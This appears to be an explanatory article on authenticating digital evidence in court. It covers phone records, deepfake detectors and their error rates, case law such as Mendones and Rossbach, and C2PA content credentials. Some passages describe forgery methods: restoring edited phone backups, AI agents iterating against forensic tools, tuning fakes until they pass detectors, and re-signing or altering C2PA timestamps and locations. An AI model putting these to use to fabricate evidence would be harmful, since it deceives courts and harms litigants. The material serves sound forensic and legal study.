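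Honest people's phones can look suspicious too. *Device-Life Boundary Indicators and the Classification of Restored Versus Native Records* (Addai, 2026) describes how a new Android phone, once its owner restores their old data, contains calls, messages and photos from before they had the phone. Some apps' data stores keep the original dates, while others date every record to the transfer. If the wife changed phones on March 15, her genuine message might appear to have arrived twelve days after she says she found it.

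The examiner's software can also make mistakes. According to *A Symbolic-Neural Framework for Context-Aware Evidence Extraction from Mobile SQLite Databases* (2026), a modern forensic image routinely contains hundreds of databases and thousands of tables, so examiners need automated tools. These can miss a real record, report one record as several, or report one that has no basis in the data. In one example, a tool misreads a WhatsApp identifier and reports a phone number whose digits differ from the stored ones, which would be a serious error in a dispute over who called whom. A good report therefore gives the table and row for each finding, so that the other side's expert can check the original entry.

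### Getting records from other people

Some of these records belong to the husband or to a company. In a federal civil case, Rule 34 lets the wife's lawyer request files and ask to inspect a device. The lawyer can also specify the format, and should usually ask for native files, meaning files as the device or program stored them.

In *Rossbach v. Montefiore Medical Center*, a woman suing a New York hospital for sexual harassment produced a picture of text messages she said were from the man she accused. She first supplied a PDF, then a JPEG when the defendants asked for the original format after her deposition. She said she had used an iPhone X to photograph the cracked, flickering screen of her old iPhone 5. According to the New York Law Journal (2021), the picture showed no crack or flicker and lacked the metadata that an iPhone X attaches to photos. Berman writes that a defense expert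 also showed that the old phone could not have displayed one of the emojis in that form. The court called the image a fabrication and dismissed the case. An appeals court later upheld part of the ruling and vacated another part.

Getting access to a whole phone is harder because it contains so much of a person's private life. The law firm Sidley (2018) described a case in which a Florida federal court refused to order forensic examination of a plaintiff's computer and phone because it thought this was out of proportion to the needs of the case. The court did order the plaintiff to produce text messages and sit for another deposition. The wife would have a better chance if she asked for a neutral examiner to look only at her husband's calls on one night.

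Criminal defendants can struggle as well. In *United States v. Martinez* (2026), also in the agenda book, a defendant said that wiretap recordings were fabricated or altered, possibly with AI, and asked to inspect the equipment that had captured them. The court refused, reasoning that the government could authenticate the recordings by describing a process that produces accurate results, and that the defendant could take his arguments to the jury. Capra calls this "less than ideal" because bare claims of manipulation would then reach the jury. The refusal also hurts a defendant whose complaint is valid, since he may need to inspect the equipment to find evidence for it.

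Phone companies and platforms are not parties to the case, so a lawyer has to subpoena them. The Stored Communications Act, a federal statute, generally bars them from giving the contents of messages to private litigants in response to a civil subpoena. They can still supply other records, such as the time of a call and the numbers involved, and an account holder can consent to the release of contents. Account records can be valuable when a fake has spread widely. EDRM's *A Deep Dive Into the Pikesville, MD, Racist/Antisemitic Deepfake Audio* traces the fake recording of the school principal to an email sent from a Gmail account to three teachers, including the athletic director who had made the recording. He could truthfully have testified that it arrived in his inbox, so it was more useful to find out who controlled the Gmail account.

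A party can also ask the other side to admit that a recording is authentic. Mitchell reports that the plaintiff in *Huang v. Tesla* tried this with the video of Elon Musk, and that the court criticized Tesla for refusing. *Deepfakes in Court*, an article in the University of Chicago Legal Forum, proposes that judges require parties to raise suspected AI material at the early pretrial conferences, while there is still time for discovery and hiring experts. That would work in a lawsuit that lasts two years, but a protective-order hearing may take place within weeks, before a phone company has answered a subpoena. The judge may have to protect the wife temporarily and look at the records later.

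### When someone has destroyed the evidence

Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 37(e) applies, as *Woods v. Scissons* (2021) explains, when a party loses electronic data because it failed to take reasonable steps to preserve it, and further discovery cannot replace the data. If the loss harms the other side, the court can order measures no greater than necessary to cure the harm. If the party meant to deprive the other side of the data, the court can tell the jury to presume that the data was unfavorable to that party, or can end the case.

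Deletion can leave traces. In *Jones v. Riot Hospitality Group* (2024), the defendants obtained messages suggesting that the plaintiff had "abruptly stopped communicating" with people she used to message almost daily. The trial court found that she had deliberately deleted texts and coordinated with witnesses to do the same, and an appeals court upheld the dismissal of her case, according to Sidley. In another case, in Arizona's federal district court, a plaintiff ran wiping software on devices the day before giving them to a court-appointed expert. The expert could still tell that the plaintiff had destroyed potentially relevant data, but nobody could recover it.

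Courts differ over routine deletion. EDRM's *EEOC v. Mia Aesthetics Clinic ATL, LLC* (2026) describes a clinic that lost its Slack and Google Voice data and argued that it had merely failed to suspend the normal operation of its systems, a defense the court rejected. But EDRM's *No Sanctions for Breach of Duty to Preserve Video* describes a prisoner's lawsuit in which the camera system recorded over the footage before officials processed his written requests. The court imposed no penalty because he had not shown that the loss harmed his case, which is hard to do without the footage.

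### How the *Mendones* fakes came apart

*Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield* was a California housing dispute. In March 2025 the plaintiffs asked Judge Victoria Kolakowski to rule for them without a trial, and submitted videos that seemed to show a witness named Geri Haas. The judge noticed that the face was expressionless and the footage looped. At a hearing in June, one plaintiff, Maridol Mendones, said that some of the people in the suspect exhibits were dead or unreachable. The judge then ordered the plaintiffs to answer questions under oath.

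Berman quotes the judge's analysis of the answers. Mendones conceded that the videos involved AI but said that Haas had supplied the testimonial. The metadata for one video named an iPhone 6 Plus running iOS 12.5.5. The judge replied that Apple's AI features require at least an iPhone 15 Pro and iOS 18, and found the explanation unbelievable. The judge had already picked out the fakes by looking at them, and used the metadata to discredit the excuse.

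The point about Apple's features is weak on its own, because anyone can make a deepfake with another company's software and then write "iPhone 6 Plus" into the file. The judge also suspected that someone had added metadata later, partly because the files contained an unexpected copyright claim. Still, the metadata hurt the plaintiffs either way. If it was accurate, a phone camera had recorded the scene, and the AI excuse did not explain why the witness looked robotic. If it was false, someone had planted it. Haas could have done so, but the other exhibits made this hard to believe. One was a black-and-white doorbell camera picture with a man in color. Two more supposedly showed chats on Instagram and Zoom but had the same menu bar.

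The judge dismissed the case in September 2025, at a hearing that the plaintiffs did not attend. eDiscovery Today's *Deepfake Videos and Images Lead to Terminating Sanctions* (2025) reports that she declined to refer them for prosecution, which she thought "simultaneously too severe and not sufficiently remedial." She also considered just excluding the fakes, but worried that other fakes "might sneak through." The court lacked the resources to examine the remaining exhibits, and dismissal meant it did not have to decide which of them were real.

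### Answering a deepfake claim in *DeMissie v. Ford*

Daniel DeMissie sued the Las Vegas police as well as the casino company after his arrest in June 2023, and said that the police body camera footage was deepfaked too. According to *Demissie v. Ford* (2025), an early order from the U.S. District Court for the District of Nevada, the police said they had already given him the native footage, and his claim appeared to rest on his own belief. He also asked to postpone his deposition, arguing that someone might manipulate the recording, but the judge refused.

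In 2026 DeMissie made a more specific claim, that a 2.44-second jolt in the casino footage could not occur naturally. The police systems administrator swore that the department could not add sound or video to the original. The casino company's forensic analyst reported that its files were authentic "to a high degree of professional certainty." DeMissie rebutted neither, and the court rejected his claim. Because he sought a remedy for tampering, he had to prove the tampering by a preponderance of the evidence. Capra notes in the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules agenda book that losing on that issue is different from a ruling that the footage was admissible.

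The result seems right, because a jolt can have ordinary causes such as dropped frames. But the administrator worked for a party that DeMissie was accusing of fabrication, and the quoted part of the declaration describes what the department can do, not what happened to this file. Against a better-supported challenge, a hash from when the camera uploaded the footage and a log of everyone who had opened it since would be more convincing than the declaration.

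### False evidence from an informant

In *United States v. Hernandez*, an informant in Texas gave the government false audiovisual evidence, and a grand jury indicted an innocent person. The government later had the case against that person dismissed without explanation. The details came out in January 2026, when a court sentenced the informant for obstruction of justice. The Federal Judicial Center, the courts' research agency, found the case through a survey of federal judges it conducted for the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules.

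The May 2026 Forbes article *A Confidential Informant's Deepfake Indicted An Innocent Person* treats this as a deepfake case, but the Center's memo refers only to "false audiovisual evidence" and does not explain how the informant made it. The informant might have used AI, but could also have staged a scene or edited a real recording.

Whatever the method, a chain of custody that began with the investigators would not have caught it. Even if they had logged and hashed the file perfectly from the moment the informant handed it over, every later check would have matched. Disclosure comes too late to prevent an indictment, because the defense does not take part in grand jury proceedings and most federal evidence rules don't apply there. According to the Forbes article, the innocent defendant's lawyer did not have the file when it mattered. The best protection at that stage would be for investigators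 to examine the informant's device before relying on what came from it. It is unclear whether they did so here.

### What a forger would have to change

Anyone can rewrite a file's date, location and device name with free software. The forgers in *Rossbach* and *Mendones* did poor work, but courts can only write opinions about the forgeries they catch, so these cases do not show how often a careful forger succeeds.

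To fake a voicemail, a careful forger who controls a phone needs a database entry with the right number in the sequence, an audio file in the right format, and file system dates that agree with both. Phones make it difficult to edit these databases directly, and getting around the restrictions can leave traces. The forger can avoid that by editing a backup on a computer and restoring it to a phone. The restored phone may contain odd dates, but as Addai explains, so does an honestly restored one. An examiner who can tell that a message arrived through a restore should therefore ask for the backup and the earlier phone.

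AI agents, programs that can carry out long computer tasks on their own, probably make it easier to fake a phone's records. An agent could write the software to edit the databases, try it on a spare phone, run a forensic tool on the result, and fix whatever the tool flags. Device examination is hard to fool largely because few people know how all these records fit together, and a capable agent could supply that knowledge. It is unclear how reliably current agents could produce a phone that would fool a good examiner.

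An agent working on the wife's phone still could not alter the phone companies' records without breaking into their systems. *Intelligent Forensics in Next-Generation Mobile Networks* (2026) recommends comparing a phone's account of events with independent traces from the network, partly because some events on the radio link never reach the phone's logs. The wife's lawyer should therefore first ask both phone companies to preserve their records. If she has traded in her phone and the companies have already deleted the records, a copy of the audio may be all that is left to examine.

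## Detectors and expert opinion drawn from the file alone

If the wife has only a copy of the message, an analyst can still examine the sound itself. Recording equipment and editing software leave traces in audio, images and video, and analysts can search for these traces by hand or automatically with detectors. With the hearing two weeks away, a commercial detector is attractive because the husband could upload the message and have a score within minutes, without a subpoena or access to anyone's phone.

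### Traces an analyst can look for

Camera sensors have small manufacturing flaws that make some pixels always record slightly too much light and others slightly too little. To find a camera's pattern of flaws, an analyst takes several dozen photos with it, subtracts a smoothed version of each photo from the original, and averages the remainders. The scenes differ and mostly cancel out, while the flaws remain. The analyst then treats the disputed photo the same way and measures how well its remainder correlates with the pattern. A strong correlation ties the photo to that camera. If one patch of a matching photo shows no correlation, someone may have pasted it in. This method needs the camera, or other photos from it, so it isn't purely a test of the file. Heavy compression and phones' image processing weaken the pattern.

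Saving a picture as a JPEG more than once also leaves traces. The format turns each block of 8 by 8 pixels into 64 numbers and rounds each number to a multiple of some step. Suppose a camera saves a picture with a step of 3, and an editing program later saves it with a step of 2. The first save leaves only multiples of 3. Rounding those to multiples of 2, with halves going up, gives 0, 4, 6, 10, 12 and so on. The values 2, 8 and 14 are missing, although they would normally appear in a picture saved only once, with a step of 2. In real files, other rounding partly fills these gaps. If the gaps appear everywhere except around one face, the face probably came from somewhere else. But messaging apps and social networks recompress nearly everything, so a second save usually has an innocent explanation.

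An analyst can use a ruler to check whether the lighting in a picture is consistent. With a single light source, a straight line from a point on a shadow through the part of the object that cast it should lead to the light, so lines drawn from several objects should all meet at one point. If the lines for one person miss that point, the picture is probably a composite or synthetic, unless a wide-angle lens has bent them.

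To examine a voice recording, the analyst plots a spectrogram, which shows how much energy the sound has at each frequency over time. Voice-cloning software builds the final sound wave with a component called a vocoder, which can leave regular patterns that a human throat does not produce. The analyst also listens for missing breaths and for background noise that stops abruptly between phrases. But a conventional phone connection discards almost everything above about 3,400 hertz, so a cloned voicemail loses any clues in the higher frequencies, and a genuine one also sounds thin and processed.

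According to the charging documents, one analyst found traces of AI-generated content in the fake recording of the school principal, along with background noise that a person had added for realism. Hany Farid, the second analyst, concluded that someone had spliced several recordings together. Such findings are more useful than a bare score because the other side's expert can examine the same second of audio and dispute them. But finding no traces proves little, since a good fake may contain none that the analyst knows to look for.

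### How a detector arrives at a score

Most current detectors are neural networks, programs that learn from examples instead of following hand-written rules. The developer collects files known to be genuine and files known to be synthetic, and trains the network to tell them apart. The network may use compression traces, vocoder patterns, or features that nobody has named.

For a new file, the network adds up the evidence into a single number, *z*, which can be positive or negative. It then converts *z* into a score between 0 and 1 with the formula 1/(1 + e<sup>−*z*</sup>). If *z* is 1.8, the score is 0.86, and the screen might show "86% fake." For a video, the detector may score many frames separately and average the results.

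Someone also has to choose the threshold score above which the detector flags a file. Lowering the threshold raises both the sensitivity, which is the share of fakes that the detector flags, and the false alarm rate, which is the share of genuine files that it flags.

The network can also learn to detect something other than fakery. If all the genuine voices in the training set came from audiobooks and all the fakes from one cloning program, it may learn to recognize audiobooks. It would then do very well on test files from the same collection and badly on voicemails, which resemble neither the audiobooks nor the fakes.

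### Results on unfamiliar material

Developers have known about this problem for years. In Facebook's 2020 Deepfake Detection Challenge, the leading entries scored above 80 percent on the public test set, but the winning entry was about 65 percent accurate on videos its developers had not seen. Those videos are now outdated, but the same drop appears in newer tests.

*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra and colleagues, 2025) collected material that people encountered online in 2024, including 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images. Its main measure was AUC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen fake higher than a randomly chosen genuine file. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. The AUC of leading open-source detectors was lower than on earlier benchmarks by 50 percent for video, 48 percent for audio and 45 percent for images. A 50 percent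 drop from 0.96, for example, gives 0.48, which is no better than guessing.

Commercial detectors did better. The best were roughly 89 percent accurate on audio, 82 percent on images and 78 percent on video, though they were less accurate than human forensic analysts. Generators have improved a lot since 2024, so a detector that has not kept up would probably do worse on a fake made today.

*Fit for Purpose?* (Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on political deepfakes that had circulated on social media. Paid tools generally did better than free ones, but none did well, and simple changes to a file could cause errors, especially with video.

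The most relevant experiment for the wife's voicemail is in *Replay Attacks Against Audio Deepfake Detection* (Müller and colleagues, 2025). The researchers played synthetic speech through loudspeakers and re-recorded it with microphones, as a forger might do when leaving a fake message by phone. The best detector's equal error rate, measured at the threshold where it misses fakes and wrongly flags genuine files at the same rate, rose from 4.7 percent to 18.2 percent. Retraining the detector with simulated room echoes lowered the rate only to 11 percent.

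People who can't afford an expert may ask a chatbot whether a video is real. In January 2026 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, reported a test of three chatbots on 20 videos made with Sora, OpenAI's video generator. Sora put a visible mark on its videos, but free tools could remove it. Without the mark, Grok failed to identify the videos as AI-generated 95 percent of the time, ChatGPT 92.5 percent and Gemini 78 percent. With the mark, the failure rates were 30 percent, 7.5 percent and zero, so the chatbots were relying mostly on the mark. Newer models may do better, but nobody should rely on a chatbot's assurance in court without evidence that they do.

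### What a flagged file is worth

Suppose a detector catches 90 percent of fakes and wrongly flags 5 percent of genuine messages, which would be good performance on unfamiliar material. In the earlier example of 1,000 voice messages, of which 20 are fake, it would flag 18 of the fakes and 49 of the 980 genuine messages. Only about 27 percent of the 67 flagged messages would be fake. If 500 of the 1,000 messages were fake, the detector would flag 450 fakes and 25 genuine messages, so about 95 percent of the flagged messages would be fake.

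The detector is equally good in both cases, but the base rate (the share of messages that are fake) differs. A flag multiplies the odds that a message is fake by 90/5, or 18. When 2 percent of messages are fake, the odds start at 1 to 49 and rise to 18 to 49, still well below even.

The same reasoning explains why a court can't treat "86% fake" as an 86 percent probability. At best, the developer has calibrated the scores, so that 86 percent of the files with this score in the developer's test collection were fake. Suppose half of that collection was fake. The score then raises the odds that a file is fake from even to 86 to 14, multiplying them by about 6. If only 2 percent of voice messages are fake, a message with this score has about an 11 percent probability of being fake. Many detectors are not well calibrated even on familiar material, which makes their scores even less informative.

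The table compares these results with a flag from a detector that has the 18.2 percent equal error rate from the replay experiment.

| Share of messages that are fake | Flagged, 90% sensitivity and 5% false alarms | Flagged, 18.2% equal error rate | Calibrated score of "86% fake" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 27% | 8% | 11% |
| 30% | 89% | 66% | 72% |
| 50% | 95% | 82% | 86% |

No general base rate fits the wife's message exactly, because the judge also has evidence about this particular couple. Suppose the phone records and the receipt from the cloning service lead the judge to think the message is 60 percent likely to be a clone. A flag from the better detector would raise that estimate to about 96 percent. If the records instead showed a call from the husband's phone and the judge started at 5 percent, the same flag would raise the estimate only to about 49 percent.

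An audio expert can't supply either final figure, since the spectrogram contains no information about the receipt. The expert can tell the court how often the detector gives a score like this one to fakes, and how often to genuine recordings of similar quality. An analyst who examines the file should form an opinion before hearing about the receipt. Otherwise the receipt may influence that opinion, and the judge will count it twice.

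A clean result needs the same care. If half the messages are fake, the better detector leaves 525 of the 1,000 unflagged, and 50 of those are fake, so the wife could not fairly present a low score as proof that her husband spoke.

All of these figures apply only if nobody has tailored the fake to pass the detector. A forger with access to the detector can make 20 versions of a fake and keep one that passes. If each version independently has a 10 percent chance of passing, the chance that at least one does is 88 percent. In practice the versions would resemble each other, which would lower that chance, but the forger could also change the method after each failure. The forger may not know which detector will be used in court, but detectors trained on similar data probably miss some of the same fakes.

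The husband can game the test too, by running a genuine message through several detectors and showing the court only a result that flags it. If he uses ten detectors, each with an independent 5 percent false alarm rate, there is a 40 percent chance that at least one flags the message. A judge should therefore ask which other tools a party tried and what the results were.

### What the federal committee heard in October 2026

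In May 2026 the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules postponed action on draft Rule 707, which would hold machine output to the reliability test for expert testimony, and planned to study the rule and deepfakes further at its next meeting. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the deepfake panel that opened that meeting in Boston on October 15. Shira Anderson, policy counsel at OpenAI, said that AI images keep improving and that she did not believe there would ever be a scientific method for detecting them. Devin Norder, a director of product management at Meta, said that people cannot tell the output of recent models from authentic material, which is consistent with the experiments on human judgment.

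Brinsa takes this as an honest assessment from people well placed to know, but as a prediction rather than a proof. Some extra caution is reasonable because Anderson and Norder both work on the labels and credentials that would replace detection, and their jobs are in policy and product management, not forensic research. On the other hand, an AI company is presumably uncomfortable telling the committee that its products are undetectable.

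A mathematical argument supports Anderson. For any detector, sensitivity minus the false alarm rate cannot exceed the statistical distance between genuine and synthetic files, which is 0 if the two populations are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. A detector with 90 percent sensitivity and 5 percent false alarms needs a distance of at least 0.85. If generators reduced the distance to 0.1, a detector with 5 percent false alarms could catch at most 15 percent of fakes. Phone software is also reducing the distance, because it now uses neural networks to sharpen and fill in genuine photos.

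This argument does not show that generators will get that close. Developers mainly train them to produce output that people find convincing, which does not require copying every statistical trace of a real sensor or room. A detector needs only one consistent difference that survives compression. I expect detection to get harder, particularly for short and heavily compressed files, but "never" is a stronger claim than the evidence supports.

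The panel also included Farid, now at Dartmouth; V.S. Subrahmanian of Northwestern University; James Horan of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST); a forensic expert witness; and a litigation support lead from the federal defender system. Brinsa does not report their views, and notes that the coverage focused on the industry warning, as in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026). Brinsa's account therefore does not establish that the panel shared Anderson's prediction or that nobody defended detection.

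PYMNTS's *Deepfakes Leave Digital Forensics Expert Doubting His Abilities* (2026) had already reported in June that the rise of deepfakes had left Farid unsure of his own skills. His admission is more persuasive than a similar one from a competitor because he co-founded a company that sells deepfake detection, which gives him a commercial reason to sound confident.

Capra's proposed list of eight facts that could support a claim of fabrication does not include a detector's score. Brinsa counts at most two that concern what a person can see or hear in the item, and concludes that the rest are about paperwork and the surrounding world. This slightly understates what the file can show, since an analyst with nothing else could look for four of the eight: odd metadata, inconsistent timestamps, compression artifacts and sound that is out of sync with the picture.

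### Why a New Hampshire jury acquitted Jaxen Cole

In September 2026 a New Hampshire jury acquitted Jaxen Cole in the first prosecution under the state's deepfake law. Proving that the content was AI-generated was probably not the difficulty in the case, although Sandle (2026), in *New Hampshire deepfake acquittal highlights evidentiary gap*, presented the verdict as an example of how hard such proof is.

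Prosecutors accused Cole of posting police body camera footage in which he had changed an officer's voice. The Laconia Daily Sun reported that in the video, the officer asks why Cole took off up a hill, then congratulates him and says he enjoys Cole's videos. The police had the original footage, and anyone could play the two versions side by side and hear which words differed, so the prosecution did not need a detector to show that the voice had changed.

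The prosecution also did not have to identify the software. The New Hampshire General Court's *Fraudulent Use of Deepfakes* defines a deepfake as media in which someone's face, body or voice "has been digitally altered" so that, for example, they appear to say something they never said. The prosecution did have to prove that Cole acted knowingly and for the purpose of embarrassing, harassing or otherwise harming the officer. The law exempts satire and parody.

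Cole's lawyer based the defense on that exemption, telling The Laconia Daily Sun before the trial that the video was "clearly protected as satire or parody" and that the legislature had not meant the law to cover it. This argument makes little sense unless someone had altered the voice. Martin reported acquittals on both counts in *Jury finds internet personality not guilty on felony deepfake charges*. Jurors may have had doubts about who made the video or why, but a dispute over whether it was fake seems unlikely.

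Another New Hampshire jury had acquitted Steven Kramer in June 2025 of voter suppression and impersonating a candidate. The charges arose from robocalls that imitated President Biden's voice before the state's 2024 primary. Kramer admitted orchestrating the message, according to *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden* (Ramer, 2025), so the acquittal was not due to an inability to show that the voice was synthetic.

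## Signed content credentials

A camera or program that adds a content credential records a file's origin when the file is created, whereas a detector has to infer the origin from traces left in the file. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that includes Adobe, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. C2PA (2025) explains that the group preferred established technologies to new ones, and the standard uses the same general kind of certificate that secures websites.

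An ordinary voicemail has no credential. But suppose the wife also found the bedroom door smashed on the morning she found the message. She photographed the door with a phone that adds credentials, cropped the picture in an editing app, and sent it to her lawyer.

### How a digital signature works

A digital signature is a number that a signer computes from a file's hash and a secret number, the private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature fits the hash, but cannot use that key to produce a new signature.

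A example with small numbers shows how RSA, one of the signature methods that C2PA allows, works. The public key is the pair 33 and 3, and the private key is 7. If the hash is 5, the signer raises 5 to the seventh power, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 14, as the signature. To check it, anyone can raise 14 to the third power, divide by 33 and get a remainder of 5, which matches the hash. If someone alters the picture and the hash becomes 6, the old signature no longer matches, and making a new one requires the private key.

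In this example the private key is easy to find, because 33 is obviously 3 times 11 and anyone who knows both factors can work out the 7. C2PA requires RSA numbers of at least 2,048 bits, or about 617 decimal digits, and nobody has published a practical way to factor well-chosen numbers that large. (Real signatures also add padding to the hash.)

The signature shows that someone with the private key signed this hash, but not who. To identify the signer, the validator (the software that checks a credential) needs a certificate, a signed statement in which a certificate authority says that a public key belongs to a particular holder between two dates. That authority may have its own certificate from a higher authority, and so on up the chain. The validator can stop when it reaches an authority on a trust list. C2PA publishes one trust list for cameras and software and another for timestamp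 services. It designed the first for products rather than people, so the certificate on the wife's picture would identify her phone's maker or model, but not her.

### From the phone to the editing app

C2PA (2026) sets out the steps in version 2.3 of its specification. When the wife takes the picture, her phone writes assertions, which are statements about the file, such as the device model and the time. It also hashes the picture and records the result as another assertion. The hash has to skip the part of the file that will hold the credential, because a credential cannot contain a hash of itself. The phone then lists the assertions and their hashes in a document called the claim, and signs it. The assertions, claim and signature make up a manifest, the technical name for a content credential, which the phone embeds in the picture file.

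One signature protects all of this. If a forger changes a pixel, the picture no longer matches the hash in the assertion. If the forger updates the assertion, it no longer matches the claim, and if the forger updates the claim too, the signature is no longer valid.

The phone should also get a timestamp if it can. It sends a hash of the signature to a timestamp service, which adds the current time, signs the combination and sends it back. The service never receives the picture. If the phone is offline, other software can add a timestamp later, but that shows only that the signature existed by the later date.

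Here, a valid credential ties the picture to a key in a particular kind of phone. The court must trust that the phone's maker kept the key secret and wrote software that signs only what the sensor records. The court still does not know who smashed the door. The maker also does not vouch for everything in the manifest. C2PA separates "created" assertions, which it attributes to the signer, from "gathered" ones, which come from elsewhere. If the wife types the caption "what he did last night," a valid credential can include it as a gathered assertion.

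Next, the wife crops a pile of laundry out of the picture. The editing app checks the phone's manifest and stores the result. It then writes and signs a new manifest that lists the crop and contains a hash of the cropped picture. It keeps the phone's manifest inside the new one as an "ingredient." The app may remove some of the phone's assertions, such as the location, but it must list what it removed. C2PA forbids it to remove the record of earlier edits or the hash of the original picture.

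Cropping weakens the link between the picture and the phone. The phone's signature still matches the phone's claim, but the original pixels are gone, so a validator can recompute the picture hash only for the newest manifest. The court must therefore trust the app's record of what it opened and changed. If the phone signed a thumbnail along with the picture, the judge can at least compare it with the cropped picture by eye. It is better for the wife to keep the original file and for her lawyer to offer both versions.

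*Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) describes re-signing attacks, in which someone strips a file's manifest, such as one made by a phone, and attaches another with altered assertions. A forger without the phone's private key has to use another signer, so an expert should check who signed the file as well as whether it passes validation. A missing credential proves little, because many apps remove credentials, although a watermark can sometimes lead back to a stored copy.

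### What a validator checks for the court

Before the hearing, an expert runs the cropped picture through a validator, which performs the checks below.

| Check | What a pass establishes | What it leaves open | Whom the court must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture hash | The protected bytes have not changed since signing | Changes before signing, and changes to unprotected bytes | The validator's maker |
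| Signature | Somebody with the private key signed this claim | Who else had the key, and whether the assertions are true | Whoever guards the key |
| Certificate and trust list | A listed authority linked the key to this product | Whether someone tricked or modified the product | The authority, and whoever maintains the list |
| Timestamp | The signature existed by that time | How much earlier someone took the picture | The timestamp service |
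| Revocation status | The authority has not reported the certificate as withdrawn | Flaws and thefts that nobody has discovered | The authority |
| Edit history | The app recorded these edits | Edits that the app did not record | The app's maker |

C2PA calls a manifest "valid" if it passes the checks on its contents, signature and dates, and "trusted" if its certificate also traces back to an authority on a trust list. The difference matters because anyone can make a certificate with a phone maker's name on it. Users can also add authorities to their own validator's list. A lawyer who hears an expert say that a credential passed should ask which list the expert used.

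A picture with a trusted credential can still mislead. The wife could have smashed the door herself, and the picture would still pass every check. Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026), writing for Microsoft, which co-founded C2PA, state in *Media Integrity and Authentication* that validated provenance does not prove that content is true, and that how far to believe the content depends on how far one trusts the signer. According to *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, national cybersecurity agencies also acknowledge in joint guidance that legitimate signers can sign misleading assertions.

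### Two promises and three missing ones

In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) published what they describe as the first comprehensive, independent security analysis of C2PA. Most of the team works at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, and one member is at the National Security Agency. They concluded that nobody should yet rely on C2PA for high-stakes uses, including legal evidence.

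Golaszewski and colleagues examined whether the device that signs a file and the validator that checks it would agree about what happened, even with an attacker interfering between them. They tested real validators and also used formal methods, which means describing a system mathematically and searching the description for attacks.

They found only two security promises in the specification. Under claim integrity, a validator that follows the standard can detect tampering with the credential. Under weak file integrity, it can detect changes to certain bytes of the file, but not to bytes in an "exclusion range" that the hash skips. The researchers argue that any such system also needs three further properties:

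- **Timestamp agreement:** the camera and the validator agree on the timestamp.
- **Validator consistency:** validators with the same version of the standard and the same trust lists agree on whether a claim is valid.
- **Strong file integrity:** validators detect a change to any bit of the file, including its ordinary metadata.

The researchers judge that C2PA achieves none of the five properties. For the two it promises, this verdict depends mainly on compromised keys. They found that conforming validators do not have to check whether an authority has revoked a certificate, so someone with a stolen key can rewrite a credential, sign it again and pass validation. An attacker without the key still could not alter the claim signed by the wife's phone, and the researchers call the underlying cryptography "battle tested." The other three properties can fail even when every key is safe, so those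 failures are more relevant to an ordinary family court case.

### A false location and a newer date

To demonstrate the problem with unprotected bytes, the researchers took a picture with Google's Pixel 10 Pro and changed its GPS location. ProofMode Verify, a conforming validator, did not detect the change and displayed the false location. The phone puts the location in an exclusion range, which C2PA supports so that people can remove private details after taking a picture. But this would also let someone photograph a smashed door in a friend's apartment and change the picture's location to the couple's address. The researchers suggest handling such removals with additional signatures.

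Version 2.3 of the C2PA specification has a status message for files with extra exclusion ranges. The message is only informational, so a file can still pass validation, and an expert has to look for the message in the detailed results. Even a location inside the protected bytes may be weaker evidence than it seems, since C2PA does not attribute ordinary metadata to the signer just because the hash covers it. The phone's maker vouches for the location only if the phone also puts it in a created assertion, so the husband's lawyer should ask where in the file the location came from.

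Anyone can replace the timestamp, because the timestamp service signs the phone's signature but nothing in the phone's signed data refers to the timestamp. Validators then display the new date without warning that it may not be the original.

An honest service always uses the current time, so a replacement timestamp can make a picture look newer but not older. This could still mislead a court. If the husband smashed the door a year earlier, in a quarrel the couple later settled, his wife could give the old picture a new timestamp and claim it shows damage from the night of the message, provided the phone's certificate had not expired. A capture time in a signed assertion would expose the switch, but only if someone compared it with the timestamp.

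The researchers suggest signed, timestamped assertions as a remedy. For example, the phone could fetch a timestamp and include it in the data it signs, so the signature could not have been made before that time. An outer timestamp added afterwards would show that the signature had been made by the time of that second timestamp.

### Credentials that expire, and validators that disagree

A credential can also stop working even if nobody has changed the file. Golaszewski and colleagues checked an image from a pilot program run by the Arizona Secretary of State. Its credential passed verification in January 2025 but failed a year later. They point out that federal law requires officials to keep election records for 22 months, so a credential could become unverifiable while officials must still keep the record.

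C2PA warns that a manifest without a timestamp stops being valid once the signing certificate expires, which may be what happened in Arizona. With a trusted timestamp, the validator can check whether the certificate was valid at the time of signing. C2PA argues in its security guidance that this makes manifests checkable indefinitely, even after certificates have expired or authorities have revoked them. The argument is sound in principle, but the file must have a timestamp and the validator must handle it correctly. The wife's lawyer should run a validator on the day the picture arrives and save the full report with the file, since the result may be different by the time of an appeal.

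The result can also depend on the validator. The researchers found tools that gave opposite verdicts on the same image, including on whether AI had generated it. They blame lenient rules, a certification process that does not examine source code, and missing information such as version numbers. If the two sides submit conflicting reports, the judge should ask for the detailed status codes, since one tool may have skipped a check that the other performed.

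Validators can easily skip checking whether a certificate has been revoked. C2PA relies on a protocol in which the validator queries the certificate authority about one certificate at a time. Each query reveals to the authority that someone is looking at a file from a particular signer, so the researchers say C2PA made the check optional to protect privacy. Version 2.3 directs validators to try to find a certificate's status, but it also defines a message for validators that skip the online check, and this message does not count as a failure.

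Validators could instead download the authority's whole list of revoked certificates, which would not reveal which one the user cares about. C2PA rules this out because the lists can be large and slow to download. The researchers reply that lists would protect privacy better, and they seem to be right, since a forensic examiner preparing a court report can wait for a download.

C2PA does not appear to have published a direct reply to the study. When it released version 2.3 in January 2026, it announced updates to how it validates data and detects tampering. The researchers say that version and the Pixel 10 Pro adopted some of their suggestions, but that version 2.4, released in April, addresses none of their concerns. For court use, they most strongly recommend strict revocation checks, timestamps bound to the content, and independent security audits.

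### How a Nikon camera signed a flying pug

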